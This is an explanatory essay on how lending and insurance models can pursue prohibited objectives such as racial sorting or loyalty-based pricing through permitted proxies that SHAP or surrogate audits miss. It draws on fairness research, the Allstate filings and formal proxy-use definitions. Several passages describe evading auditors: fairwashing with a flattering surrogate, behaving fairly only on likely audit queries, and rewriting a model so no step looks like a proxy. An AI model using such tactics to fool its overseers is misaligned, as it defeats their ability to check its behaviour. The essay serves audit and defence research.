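# Can a model pursue a prohibited objective through proxies that attribution audits miss?

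## The question and the audits it concerns

A lender builds a model to decide which loan applicants to accept. The law forbids it to decide by race, so it first deletes the race column from its records, but it keeps postcode. When an auditor later asks how the model reaches its decisions, the lender hands over a report that lists how much each input contributed. Income ranks highest, followed by missed payments, with postcode lower down. Race has no importance in the report because the model never received it.

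Even if everything in that report is correct, the model could be sorting applicants largely by race while using only inputs that the law permits. This could happen if most residents of some postcodes in the lender's city are Black and most residents of others are white, and the report would look much the same. Sorting by race would be a prohibited objective, a target that a system may not optimise for, whatever inputs it uses. Postcode would be a proxy, a permitted input that stands in for something prohibited. Can an auditor who works from such reports detect such sorting?

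Insurers and their regulators face the same question about premiums. It also arises for AI systems more generally, because a system may take steps that each look permitted and still reach a goal its developer has forbidden. Lending is an easier place to start because the inputs are columns in a table and what is prohibited has a name.

### Models, targets and protected attributes

A predictive model is a rule for guessing something unknown from things already known, and a computer finds this rule in past records. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, illustrates this with a spam filter. People label emails as spam or not spam. The computer finds which characteristics, such as certain phrases or sending addresses, go with each label, and the set of correlations it finds is the model. The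 lender does the same with old loans. Each row of the data represents a past borrower, with columns for what the lender knew when that person applied and another for whether the person repaid. A learning algorithm uses these rows to produce a model that turns a new applicant's details into a score, and the lender accepts everyone above a cut-off.

That further column is the training target, the quantity that the algorithm adjusts the model to predict. The choice of target can itself do harm. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer who wants a model to pick out good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, the target counts against them however well they do the job. Our lender's target is repayment, which is lawful to predict. The suspicion against this model therefore concerns race, which is neither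 among its inputs nor its target.

Race is a protected attribute, a trait that the law bars a lender or employer from basing a decision on. In the United States, protected attributes also include colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* notes that the exact list depends on the statute.

### Why deleting a column does not delete the information

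Researchers call the lender's precaution "fairness through unawareness". The modeller leaves the protected attribute out of the inputs and hopes that the model will therefore not discriminate by it. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) calls the approach "seemingly straightforward" and gives the standard objection that other variables can encode group membership.

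This is called redundant encoding. The data contain the information about race more than once, so deleting one copy leaves the others. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) includes it in a catalogue of discriminatory practices and describes it as replacing an explicit test for group membership with another test that is equivalent in practice. The best-known form is redlining, in which lenders refuse or limit services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

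Postcode alone can strongly encode group membership, but other encodings are spread thinly across many features. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visiting Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That correlation is far too small to predict anyone's gender, but a model that combines many such hints from a browsing history can predict it much more accurately, even though no single column looks suspicious. Dwork and colleagues had the same worry about advertising that draws on months or years of online activity, in which, they wrote, group membership may be "embedded holographically".

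Suppose that race, for whatever historical reason, helps to predict default in the lender's old records. A model trained with the race column would use it. If the lender deletes the column and retrains, the algorithm still uses whatever reduces its prediction errors, and a combination of the remaining columns that reproduces race will reduce them just as race did. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the resulting classifier is essentially equivalent to the old one.

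This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. The same chapter describes a hypothetical start-up that predicts people's income from their genomes. DNA carries information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, so the model would rely on ancestry even though nobody had mentioned it. Removing a few genetic markers would not prevent this. A dishonest lender could also choose proxies on purpose, and Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that such discrimination is harder to detect than open discrimination.

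The textbook's claim is about data with many inputs. If a modeller has hand-picked a few inputs that are roughly independent, there may be no good substitute for the deleted column. Even when the other inputs do encode that column, this doesn't show that a particular model uses them as a proxy for it. Postcode may reveal race, for example, while the model barely uses postcode or uses it for a reason unrelated to race.

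Deleting postcode too may remove information that is legitimately relevant to the loan. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who observe that variables that encode a protected attribute often have a demonstrable and justifiable relevance to the decision. The lender would lose accuracy, and other columns, alone or in combination, could still encode the protected attribute.

### What an attribution audit contains

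If race were an input, an auditor could check directly whether the model used it. When race is not an input, the auditor needs an account of how the model uses the inputs it does have, which software can produce. An attribution audit judges a model from such an account. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 81% of the firms then using AI employed some method of explanation.

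One kind of attribution audit divides credit for a model's output among its inputs. Suppose that the lender's average applicant scores 60 and a particular applicant scores 45. A feature attribution method might split the fifteen-point gap among missed payments (−9), low income (−7), postcode (−3) and a long spell in the same job (+4). SHAP, a widely used method, calculates such figures with a rule from game theory that considers every possible combination of inputs. The lender can produce this breakdown for one applicant or average over thousands to rank the inputs for the model as a whole. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators might handle AI, observes that individual customers mostly want the breakdown for a single applicant, while developers, validators and regulators care more about the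 model as a whole.

From a table or bar chart, the auditor infers that inputs with large figures drive the decisions and that inputs with figures near zero do not. The auditor then takes the step that matters here, concluding that a model does not discriminate if no protected attribute or obviously dubious input has a large figure. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce a sample explanation that international insurance supervisors drafted for customers, in which driving history has a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Location may stand in for race, and the 20% figure does not show whether it does, though a customer would probably find the explanation reasonable.

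The other kind of audit replaces the complex model with a simple one that people can read. *Surrogate Models*, a Society of Actuaries article on car insurance pricing, describes the steps. The insurer first trains its complex model in the usual way, then runs a second set of data through it and records the predictions. Finally, it trains an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce those predictions. This second model is the surrogate. Whether the drivers in the data actually had accidents does not directly affect how it is fitted.

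In a surrogate audit, the auditor has a set of rules, such as "accept if income exceeds a certain sum and the applicant has missed no payment for two years", and usually a fidelity figure, which is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. The auditor infers that the complex model decides by roughly these rules. At 90% fidelity, the two models still disagree on one decision in ten, and the auditor cannot identify those applicants from the figure alone.

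The two kinds overlap somewhat. LIME, another common method, makes slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple model to the results. This simple model is a surrogate, though it holds only for cases similar to that applicant's, and LIME uses it to list the inputs that mattered most.

### What the auditor can get at

Both kinds of audit can run on black-box access, where the auditor, or whoever prepares the explanation, can send inputs to the model and observe the outputs but cannot look inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares this to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. It defines white-box access as access to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the intermediate values that a model computes between input and output),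 along with the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the inside. The paper classes access to training data, documentation and code separately, as outside-the-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but typically not the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and what they observe is bound to reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues are much more cautious about relying on queries alone. They argue that auditors see only what their chosen queries bring out, that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased,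 and that a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because queries do show how the model responds to the inputs tested. Auditors must infer how it behaves on all other inputs, and that inference is weakest when the developer had reason to prepare for the audit.

In the lender's case, black-box access would let the auditor change an applicant's postcode, hold everything else fixed and see whether the score changes. A change would show that postcode matters, but not whether it matters because of race. White-box access would let the auditor search the model's intermediate values for one that tracks race and affects the score. For that search the auditor also needs to know the race of some applicants, which the lender deleted and which cannot be recovered through access to the model.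 Many auditors have even less access, because the lender ran the explanation software itself and gave them only the report.

### Three ways to miss a proxy

The simplest failure is that the prohibited attribute does not appear in the report. Because race had no column in the data, a method that divides credit among columns attributes any influence race has on the scores to postcode, income or other inputs that correlate with it. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe proxies as absorbing credit that would otherwise go to the protected attribute. The report can still be accurate and list every input. An auditor might infer the influence of race from the postcode figure, but only if they know the city's racial geography. The insurance and credit cases are relevant to this failure because they concern permitted inputs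 that track a protected attribute. The mathematical work on how SHAP divides credit among correlated inputs is also relevant.

However, an auditor who notices postcode in a report still cannot tell whether the model is using it for a prohibited purpose. Suppose there are two lenders in two cities. In one, postcode predicts default because a large factory closed and its former workers, who live nearby, cannot repay. In the other, it predicts default because it separates applicants by race, and past discrimination has left one group poorer. Both lenders produce reports in which postcode accounts for a fifth of the score. Reading either report more closely would not help, because the figures are compatible with both prohibited and permitted use. The relevant evidence is the limits that researchers have proved for explanation methods, and the work on audits that use other kinds of information.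 Examples of such audits include outcome tests, which use no explanations and compare the decisions or prices that different groups receive, and searches inside the model.

Fairwashing means deliberately presenting an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair. It can be done without software. Dwork and colleagues imagined a bank accused of refusing a loan because the applicant belonged to a protected group. In its defense, the bank points to an obviously better-qualified applicant from outside the group whom it also refused. The bank had to give up a good customer to have this example, but a lender with a surrogate model may not have to give up anything. If several small decision trees imitate its model about equally well, it can show the auditor the one that looks fairest. It could also build a model that behaves like a fair one on the queries an auditor is likely to send and unfairly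 on all others. Popoola and Sheppard use this construction to argue that an explanation method restricted to queries cannot certify a model's reasoning as fair.

The experiments on fairwashing test how far such deception can go. Audits of language models with hidden objectives, which are goals a model acts on but does not disclose when asked, are also relevant to this question. In those audits, researchers deliberately train the objective into the model so that the auditors' findings can be checked against a known answer.

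## What it means for a model to pursue a prohibited objective

A law can restrict the lender's model in three ways. It can prohibit an input, such as the applicant's race. It can prohibit an effect, such as an unjustified gap between the approval rates of Black and white applicants. Or it can prohibit an objective, such as sorting applicants by race, whatever inputs the lender uses. A lender that read every applicant's race and rejected all the Black applicants would break all three bans, but a system can also satisfy one ban and break another.

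The lender that deletes race but keeps postcode obeys the ban on using race as an input, yet it may turn away Black applicants who would have repaid as reliably as the white applicants it accepts. To avoid a racial gap in approvals, a second lender might read each applicant's race and set separate cut-offs until the approval rates match, but this breaks the ban. A third lender refuses all small loans because they cost too much to administer. It isn't aiming at race, but if Black applicants in its city tend to ask for smaller loans, and a modest fee would have covered the cost equally well, the resulting gap is unjustified.

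A system can also pursue a prohibited objective when its inputs and its treatment of each group are permitted. For example, a car insurer in a state where premiums must be based on risk might use only permitted inputs and charge every racial group the same on average, but set each premium by how unlikely the customer is to leave. Neither a list of inputs nor a comparison of racial groups would reveal the breach.

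*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) gives an example in which one input serves one prohibited objective and not another. A life insurer trains a system to predict claims, and the system charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Both African Americans and people with a family history of these cancers are likely to pay more. Prince and Schwarcz conclude that the insurer is discriminating by genetic risk, because genetic risk is why membership predicts claims. It is probably not discriminating by race, because membership would predict claims just as well among applicants of the same race.

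### Price optimisation in insurance

The imaginary car insurer has a real counterpart in price optimisation. Almost all US states forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and regulators usually take "unfairly discriminatory" to mean that differences in premium don't reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. The *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, describes how insurers depart from this standard. An insurer first estimates what each class of customer will cost. It then fits a second model to past customers' records, including whether each one renewed, to estimate how likely a customer is to stay at a given price. Finally, software searches for the set of rating factors, the multipliers that a pricing plan attaches to age, territory and so on, that best serves a business goal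 such as profit or customer retention, within limits the insurer has chosen.

Price optimisation can use the same inputs as traditional pricing and differ only in how the insurer chooses the multipliers. The white paper lists the same variables for both, including age, gender, territory and the make of the car.

Maryland's regulator acted first, declaring in October 2014 that varying rates by customers' willingness to pay was unfairly discriminatory and giving insurers until January to stop. Other states followed with their own bulletins. The Indiana Department of Insurance's *Bulletin 219* covers any "rating methodology that adapts rates based on considerations other than risk", so an insurer cannot comply just by showing that its inputs are permitted. More recently, PropertyCasualty360 (2024) reported a warning from Michigan, and Sugrim (2026) reported a bulletin in which the Texas Department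 of Insurance called it unfairly discriminatory to charge different premiums to customers with the same risk profile.

That comparison of customers has a loophole. The NAIC paper defines a risk profile as the set of characteristics that the insurer's own pricing plan uses. As the Casualty Actuarial Society pointed out, an insurer that adjusts only the multipliers still charges the same premium to everyone with the same characteristics. The insurer would pass the comparison even if it had chosen every multiplier to exploit loyal customers. The NAIC paper also suggests that regulators ask directly what the model maximises or minimises.

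### What Allstate proposed and how it came to light

In 2013 Allstate, a large US insurer, asked Maryland to approve new prices for car insurance based on a new model of risk. For some customers, the new model's premium differed from the current one by thousands of dollars. Allstate said it wanted to avoid losing customers to sticker shock, so it proposed to move each of them only part of the way to the new premium. The size of the move depended partly on "retention models" with dozens of inputs. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed the filing with Consumer Reports and concluded that the system amounted to a "suckers list" of big spenders.

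The filing gave three prices for each of 92,792 policies: the current premium, the premium under the new risk model and the premium Allstate proposed to charge. The Markup (2020) compares two 32-year-old men in the same county. One was paying $2,617 for six months and the other $814, and according to the risk model each should have paid about 22% more. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20% and the second man's by 4.8%. It proposed large increases only for customers already paying at least $1,883.97. Its proposed discounts never exceeded half a percent, although more than half of all customers were paying too much according to the risk model. One customer would have saved $5.83 on a premium of $6,149.75, which the risk model put at $1,795.52.

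The journalists also trained a small decision tree to predict whether a customer would get a large increase, a small increase or no increase. It correctly classified 99.69% of the policies held back for testing, including 356 of the 366 large increases. The tree is in effect a surrogate model with very high fidelity on those three categories. It helped to show that the proposed increases depended heavily on what customers were already paying, but not why. For the reason, the journalists relied on a 2015 letter to Louisiana's regulators, in which Allstate wrote that its retention models "estimate a customer's propensity to retain in reaction to rate changes".

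Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014 because it did not limit increases equally for customers with similar risks. Allstate says it withdrew the filing, and it called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect. The public might never have seen the pattern if Maryland's regulators had not asked for more data than Allstate first supplied. Of the hundreds of Allstate filings the journalists reviewed, only this one had enough detail about individual customers. They found retention models in filings from at least ten other states, including Michigan, but could not tell whether those models worked the same way.

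When Georgia's regulators questioned a similar plan, Allstate argued that they should approve it because state regulators had already approved its variables, but Georgia rejected it. Rich Piazza, the chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, told The Markup that the individual variables troubled him less than the objective of charging customers more if they were unlikely to leave. In Arkansas, which allowed a retention model, a spokesperson said that state law would not prohibit one, because the law bans only discrimination based partly on race, colour, creed or national origin.

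California limits insurers to a short list of approved rating factors, and Allstate allegedly achieved the same objective there using only those factors. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) reports that an actuary at the state's insurance department testified that Allstate gave unduly small discounts to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, who rarely shop around. A consultant for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog estimated the total overcharge at about $1 billion over a decade. Years of driving experience is a lawful input, and safe drivers did get discounts, so the case rests on how Allstate chose the size of each discount. The state's actuary drew on internal documents and employees' depositions as well as the pricing plan. Allstate denies taking willingness to pay into account and says the state approved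 the plan in 2011. The claim remains an allegation because the parties agreed to mediation in early 2022.

In the United Kingdom, a complaint from the charity Citizens Advice about a "loyalty penalty" and the Financial Conduct Authority's own supervisory work led to a study of the home and motor insurance market, according to Oxera's *Which direction is the FCA walking on prices?* The study found that insurers were raising renewing customers' premiums year after year, a practice known as price walking. According to PKF's *Protecting the consumer from ‘price walking’*, the regulator estimated that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their risk.

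Since January 2022, insurers may not charge a renewing customer more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. The rule bans an effect, so an auditor can check compliance by comparing the two prices, without knowing anyone's aims. An insurer could try to evade the rule by inflating the equivalent new-customer price it calculates for long-standing customers. In *General Insurance Pricing Practices*, a set of answers to firms' questions, the FCA reminds firms that they must not systematically discriminate by length of custom when calculating that price, whatever method they use. The FCA's 2025 evaluation found that price walking had declined. According to the law firm HFW, the evaluation also linked the rules to lower motor premiums but found no relationship with home premiums.

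### Where an objective can lie

A prohibited objective can be present in the designer's intention, the training target or the trained model's behaviour, and it can be present in one without the others. In Prince and Schwarcz's example, a life insurer intends only to predict claims and trains its system to do so, but the trained system charges people more because of their genetic risk.

An auditor cannot learn what a model's designer intended by querying the finished model. The evidence in the Allstate cases came from letters, depositions and remarks to investors. In 2011, for example, the company told investors that it used pricing methods it called "price optimization".

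The training target is better recorded, but the record is in code and documentation that an auditor of the finished model may not have. In price optimisation, the auditor would also have to look beyond the target of any single model. An insurer trains a retention model to predict who will renew, which is harmless in itself and could help with budgeting. The prohibited objective enters at the next step, when software searches for the multipliers that maximise profit or retention. The finished pricing plan includes those multipliers but not the objective used to choose them.

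An audit of a finished model can directly examine only its behaviour. With query access and data on claims, an auditor could find that certain customers pay more than their risk warrants. This would be strong evidence that the insurer was not following a rule that premiums must match risk. It would not establish which objective the insurer was pursuing instead, since more than one objective can produce the same prices.

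### The substitution test

An auditor who can retrain the model can run a further test. In the lender's case, the auditor measures how closely the model's scores track race in a sample of applicants whose race is known, then deletes postcode, retrains the model and measures again. If the scores track race as closely as before because the new model relies on where applicants shop, a new proxy has replaced postcode, which suggests that something in the training rewards information about race.

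The reward could come from predicting repayment, if race helps predict default in the old records, or from an aim to sort by race. The auditor can separate these explanations by breaking the correlation between race and default, for example by reweighting the records so that otherwise similar applicants of different races default equally often, and then retraining the system. If the scores still track race when it no longer helps predict repayment, race itself is part of the objective. Otherwise, the system was using race only as a means of predicting repayment.

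To test an insurer's pricing, the auditor can hold expected claims fixed and change which customers are likely to leave. A process that prices only on cost will produce the same premiums, while a price optimiser will raise them for the customers who are now more likely to stay. The auditor has to rerun every step, including the training of the retention model, because information about loyalty enters the process during that training.

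A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because even a lender determined to sort by race cannot find a new proxy if no remaining column encodes race. Reweighting can also disturb other patterns in the data, so an auditor would need to check that the scores changed for the intended reason.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) formalises an idea similar to the substitution test. It defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. In one of its examples, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

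To make this exact, they give each variable in a causal model a mechanism, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. In their main example a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

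*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30, so it should go right. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. A change in how the world works has changed the mouse's decision rule.

Similar experiments distinguish an objective from a means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. But the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on the cheese, and it would stop adapting if its choice had no effects. Kenton and colleagues use these two conditions to identify what an agent values for its own sake. Breaking the correlation between race and repayment similarly separates the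 lender's objective from its means.

They prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and objectives under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter any mechanism at will. Real audits will rarely meet these assumptions. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the true objective is missing, the procedure labels its direct causes as the objective. An auditor who tracked approvals by postcode but had no data on race might therefore conclude that the lender cared about postcodes.

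Suppose the lender trained its model only once, when a factory had closed and residents of nearby postcodes, most of them Black, were defaulting more often. The factory then reopens, and the residents repay as reliably as anyone else. The model still marks them down because its weights are fixed. It has only inherited a correlation and, like the rock, does not adapt, so under the definition it pursues neither race nor repayment, although it still does harm. If the lender retrains the model on new records, it will stop penalising those postcodes, which indicates that the training process was following repayment.

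Suppose that a regulator bans postcode, the lender retrains, and the new model relies on where applicants shop. The regulator bans that too, and the lender retrains again. Prince and Schwarcz argue that an AI system denied the obvious proxies will find less intuitive ones. Each model is fixed once trained, but the cycle of retraining adapts, so the definition can apply to the lender's process as a whole. Breaking the correlation would then show which objective the process pursues. An ordinary lender's models would stop tracking race, while a lender that kept only models that rejected enough Black applicants would continue to produce models that track it.

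### Whether a supervised model can have aims

The lender's model is supervised, meaning it was trained on examples with known answers. One could object that such a model has no aims, since it is a formula that turns an applicant's details into a score. Prince and Schwarcz also assume that an AI system cannot intentionally discriminate independently of any human.

Kenton and colleagues accept much of this objection for the finished system. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent by their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, the same way.

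The same reply works for the lender. Training selects a model that predicts the target well from the many that the lender's algorithm could have produced, and it would have selected another if the target or the data had been different. We can therefore say that the training process has an objective without supposing that the formula wants anything. But because the training process is the part of the system that adapts, an auditor who receives only the finished model cannot run the substitution test.

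Most lenders train models to predict repayment, and race is at most a means to that end. A ban on intentional discrimination would not cover this, but a ban on sorting by race by any method might. Legislators would have to decide whether using race as a means to a lawful end counts as pursuing a prohibited objective. Maryland's insurance regulator faced a similar choice when Allstate said its retention models were meant to keep customers, which is a lawful business goal. The regulator rejected the plan because customers with similar risks would not have received equal treatment.

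## What a proxy is and when a model uses one

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses example sentences to distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use. A sentence like "Postcode is a proxy for race in lending" is about proxy capacity, which is how well a feature reveals the protected attribute. Postcode can have this capacity whether or not anyone builds a model. A sentence like "The scoring model uses postcode as a proxy for race" is about proxy use, which is a computation inside a particular model that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also changes the output.

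A model may be able to infer an attribute without using it. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of an algorithm that could predict skin colour from photographs of faces. This doesn't mean that every face recognition system trained on such photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

### Proxy capacity

Weerts and colleagues write that under European law, treating people worse because of a proxy counts as direct discrimination if a court finds the proxy "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. A firm generally cannot defend direct discrimination by showing that it had a good business reason.

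The link can hold for only part of a group. In one British case, a swimming pool gave free entry to anyone who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay when women of the same age did not. The court found sex discrimination because only men lost out, even though the rule treated men of other ages the same as women.

Weerts and colleagues also distinguish simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are several features that together reveal the attribute. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year. Once many women have graduated, attendance alone is weak evidence of a person's sex. But anyone who attended and is above a certain age must be a man.

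The overall association between two columns of data is an obvious measure of capacity, but it can understate how much some categories reveal. Weerts and colleagues calculate it for the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They use mutual information, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest-scoring feature for sex is a person's relationship to the householder, at only 0.271. Yet almost everyone recorded as a husband is male and almost everyone recorded as a wife is female. The score is low because it averages over everybody, including people in categories that reveal much less.

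Tschantz adds that capacity depends on the population in which it is measured. An association might be absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a company markets a hiring tool worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which figure matters. Capacity also depends on the other inputs. For example, the language a family speaks at home is a much better predictor of immigration when the country they live in is also known. With so many ways to measure capacity, an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and find some in almost any feature.

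### Four lending rules

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) shows why capacity is not enough by describing four decision trees that a bank might use for home loans. The bank knows each applicant's postcode and level of interest in borrowing. Postcodes w1 and w2 are white areas, b1 and b2 are Black areas, and interest is unrelated to race.

The paper gives no head counts, so suppose there are 100 Black and 100 white applicants, each group is split evenly between its two postcodes, and half the applicants in every postcode are keen to borrow.

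| Tree | Whom the bank accepts | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted | Proxy use of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Yes, through race itself |
| Inferred use | Applicants from w1 and w2 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | Yes |
| No use | Applicants from w1 and b1 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | No |
| Masked use | Keen applicants from w1 and w2, unkeen ones from b1 and b2 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | Yes |

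An auditor can catch explicit use by changing the race on an application and checking whether the decision changes. This test misses inferred use because the bank never reads the applicant's race, but the auditor can detect it from the gap in approval rates between races.

In the no-use tree, w1 and b1 might be the suburbs. The bank uses postcode, which reveals race, but only to check whether an address is in a suburb, which is unrelated to race. Datta and colleagues argue that a definition that counted this as proxy use would be too restrictive to enforce, because such associations are everywhere.

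The masked tree approves 50 applicants in each group, the same as the no-use tree. But all 50 white approvals go to people who want a loan, and all 50 Black approvals go to people who don't much want one. If 80% of those who want a loan and 10% of the others accept, the bank ends up with 40 white borrowers and 5 Black ones.

An auditor who compared approval rates by race would find nothing wrong unless they looked separately at the keen applicants, among whom the bank accepts every white applicant and no Black applicant. An outside auditor can therefore detect the masking, but only by thinking to split the applicants by interest. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the same pattern could be hidden behind a combination of inputs that nobody thinks to check. Datta and colleagues conclude that the auditor should look inside the model for the step that works out race.

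### Association plus influence

Their definition splits a model into an intermediate computation and the remainder, which takes the result of that computation as one of its inputs. The model has proxy use if, for some such split, the intermediate result is a proxy for the protected attribute and changing it can change the final output. In the masked tree, the intermediate computation checks whether the postcode is b1 or b2.

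In the strict version, the intermediate result and the protected attribute must each predict the other perfectly. In the no-use tree, postcode predicts race, but race does not predict postcode, because each race has two postcodes. If prediction in one direction were enough, this harmless tree would count as proxy use.

Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. The locker room a person uses is a proxy for sex under this definition. Their individual locker is not, although you can infer sex from it just as well, because knowing someone's sex does not tell you which locker they have. Datta and colleagues replied that a model can use the locker to compute the locker room, and that this computation is the proxy.

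Real proxies are imperfect, so the definition also has a quantitative version. It measures association by normalised mutual information:

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

Here *X* is the intermediate result and *Z* is the protected attribute. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. A value of 1 means that *X* and *Z* determine each other, and 0 means that they are independent.

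Influence is the chance that the output changes when one applicant's intermediate result is replaced with that of another applicant chosen at random:

*ι* = Pr[output with the applicant's own result ≠ output with the other applicant's result]

A model has (*ε*, *δ*)-proxy use if some intermediate computation has an association of at least *ε* and an influence of at least *δ*. In the masked tree, race and the answer to "b1 or b2?" determine each other, so the association *d* is 1. A randomly chosen applicant gives a different answer half the time, and a different answer always reverses the decision, so the influence *ι* is 0.5. In the no-use tree, the question "w1 or b1?" also has an influence of 0.5, but its association with race is 0.

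The quantitative version can flag a harmless model, a problem the strict version avoids. If the no-use tree has four equally common postcodes, the raw postcode and race together have 2 bits of uncertainty. One bit remains about postcode once race is known, and none remains about race once postcode is known, so *d* = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. An auditor who set *ε* at 0.5, with a low threshold for influence, would flag the tree even though it is harmless. With 64 equally common postcodes, half of them Black areas and half white, *d* falls to about 0.17. Whether a real model is flagged therefore depends partly on thresholds that somebody has to choose.

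*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) extends the definition to linear regression. For simple models such as decision trees, an algorithm can search the text of the model for every computation that meets the thresholds. People must still decide whether a particular proxy use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues note that the law sometimes excuses a proxy because the business needs it.

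### Why inputs and outputs cannot settle the matter

It would be convenient to define proxy use without looking inside the model, from nothing more than which inputs produce which outputs in a given population. Datta and colleagues prove that this cannot work if the definition is also to have four properties that seem reasonable:

1. Explicit use. If the protected attribute is an input and changing it can change the output, the model has proxy use of it.
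2. Preprocessing. Suppose a model has proxy use, and one of its inputs can be calculated perfectly from the others. If the model calculates that input instead of receiving it, it still has proxy use.
3. Dummy. Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference to whether it has proxy use.
4. Independence. If the inputs are independent of the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use of it.

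Their Theorem 1 is that no definition satisfies all four. The proof is in a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), and uses only three yes-or-no variables.

Suppose half the lender's applicants have race coded as 0 and half as 1. The lender flips a coin for each applicant and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. It also records a "mismatch" flag, which is 1 if the coin and the race code differ and 0 if they agree. Any two of these three variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

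Now suppose that the model receives the mismatch flag and race, and approves an applicant if the two differ. Race is an input that changes the output, so the model has proxy use of race by explicit use. Adding the coin as an input that the model ignores doesn't change this, by the dummy property. The model still has proxy use, by preprocessing, if it then calculates the mismatch flag from the coin and race instead of receiving it.

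The model now compares the coin with race, then compares the result with race again, which undoes the first comparison. It therefore approves everyone whose coin came up heads. Race no longer affects the output, so the dummy property allows us to drop it, leaving a model whose only input is the coin. The coin is independent of race, so by the independence property the model does not have proxy use, which contradicts the earlier steps.

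The version that brings in race and cancels it makes the same decision for every possible applicant as the version that never reads race, so a definition based only on inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by basing their definition on how the model is written. Under their definition, only the long version has proxy use, because race appears in it as a step that affects later steps.

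A drawback of this solution is that two programs that always make the same decisions can receive different verdicts, and in this example it is hard to see whom the long version harms. Because the verdict depends on how a program is written, a dishonest lender could also rewrite a model so that no single step looks like a proxy for race. Datta and colleagues assume that the model's owner is not trying to evade the search.

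Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove a related result about a common test of bias, which changes the protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. In the German credit records they use, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so a single applicant who wants a car loan must be a man. A rule that accepts single men who want a car loan therefore agrees about every real applicant with a rule that accepts anyone single who wants one, but only the first would change its decision if an auditor changed the applicant's gender. They prove that whenever the facts about a population make a proxy possible, there is a pair of models like this, one biased by the usual test and one not.

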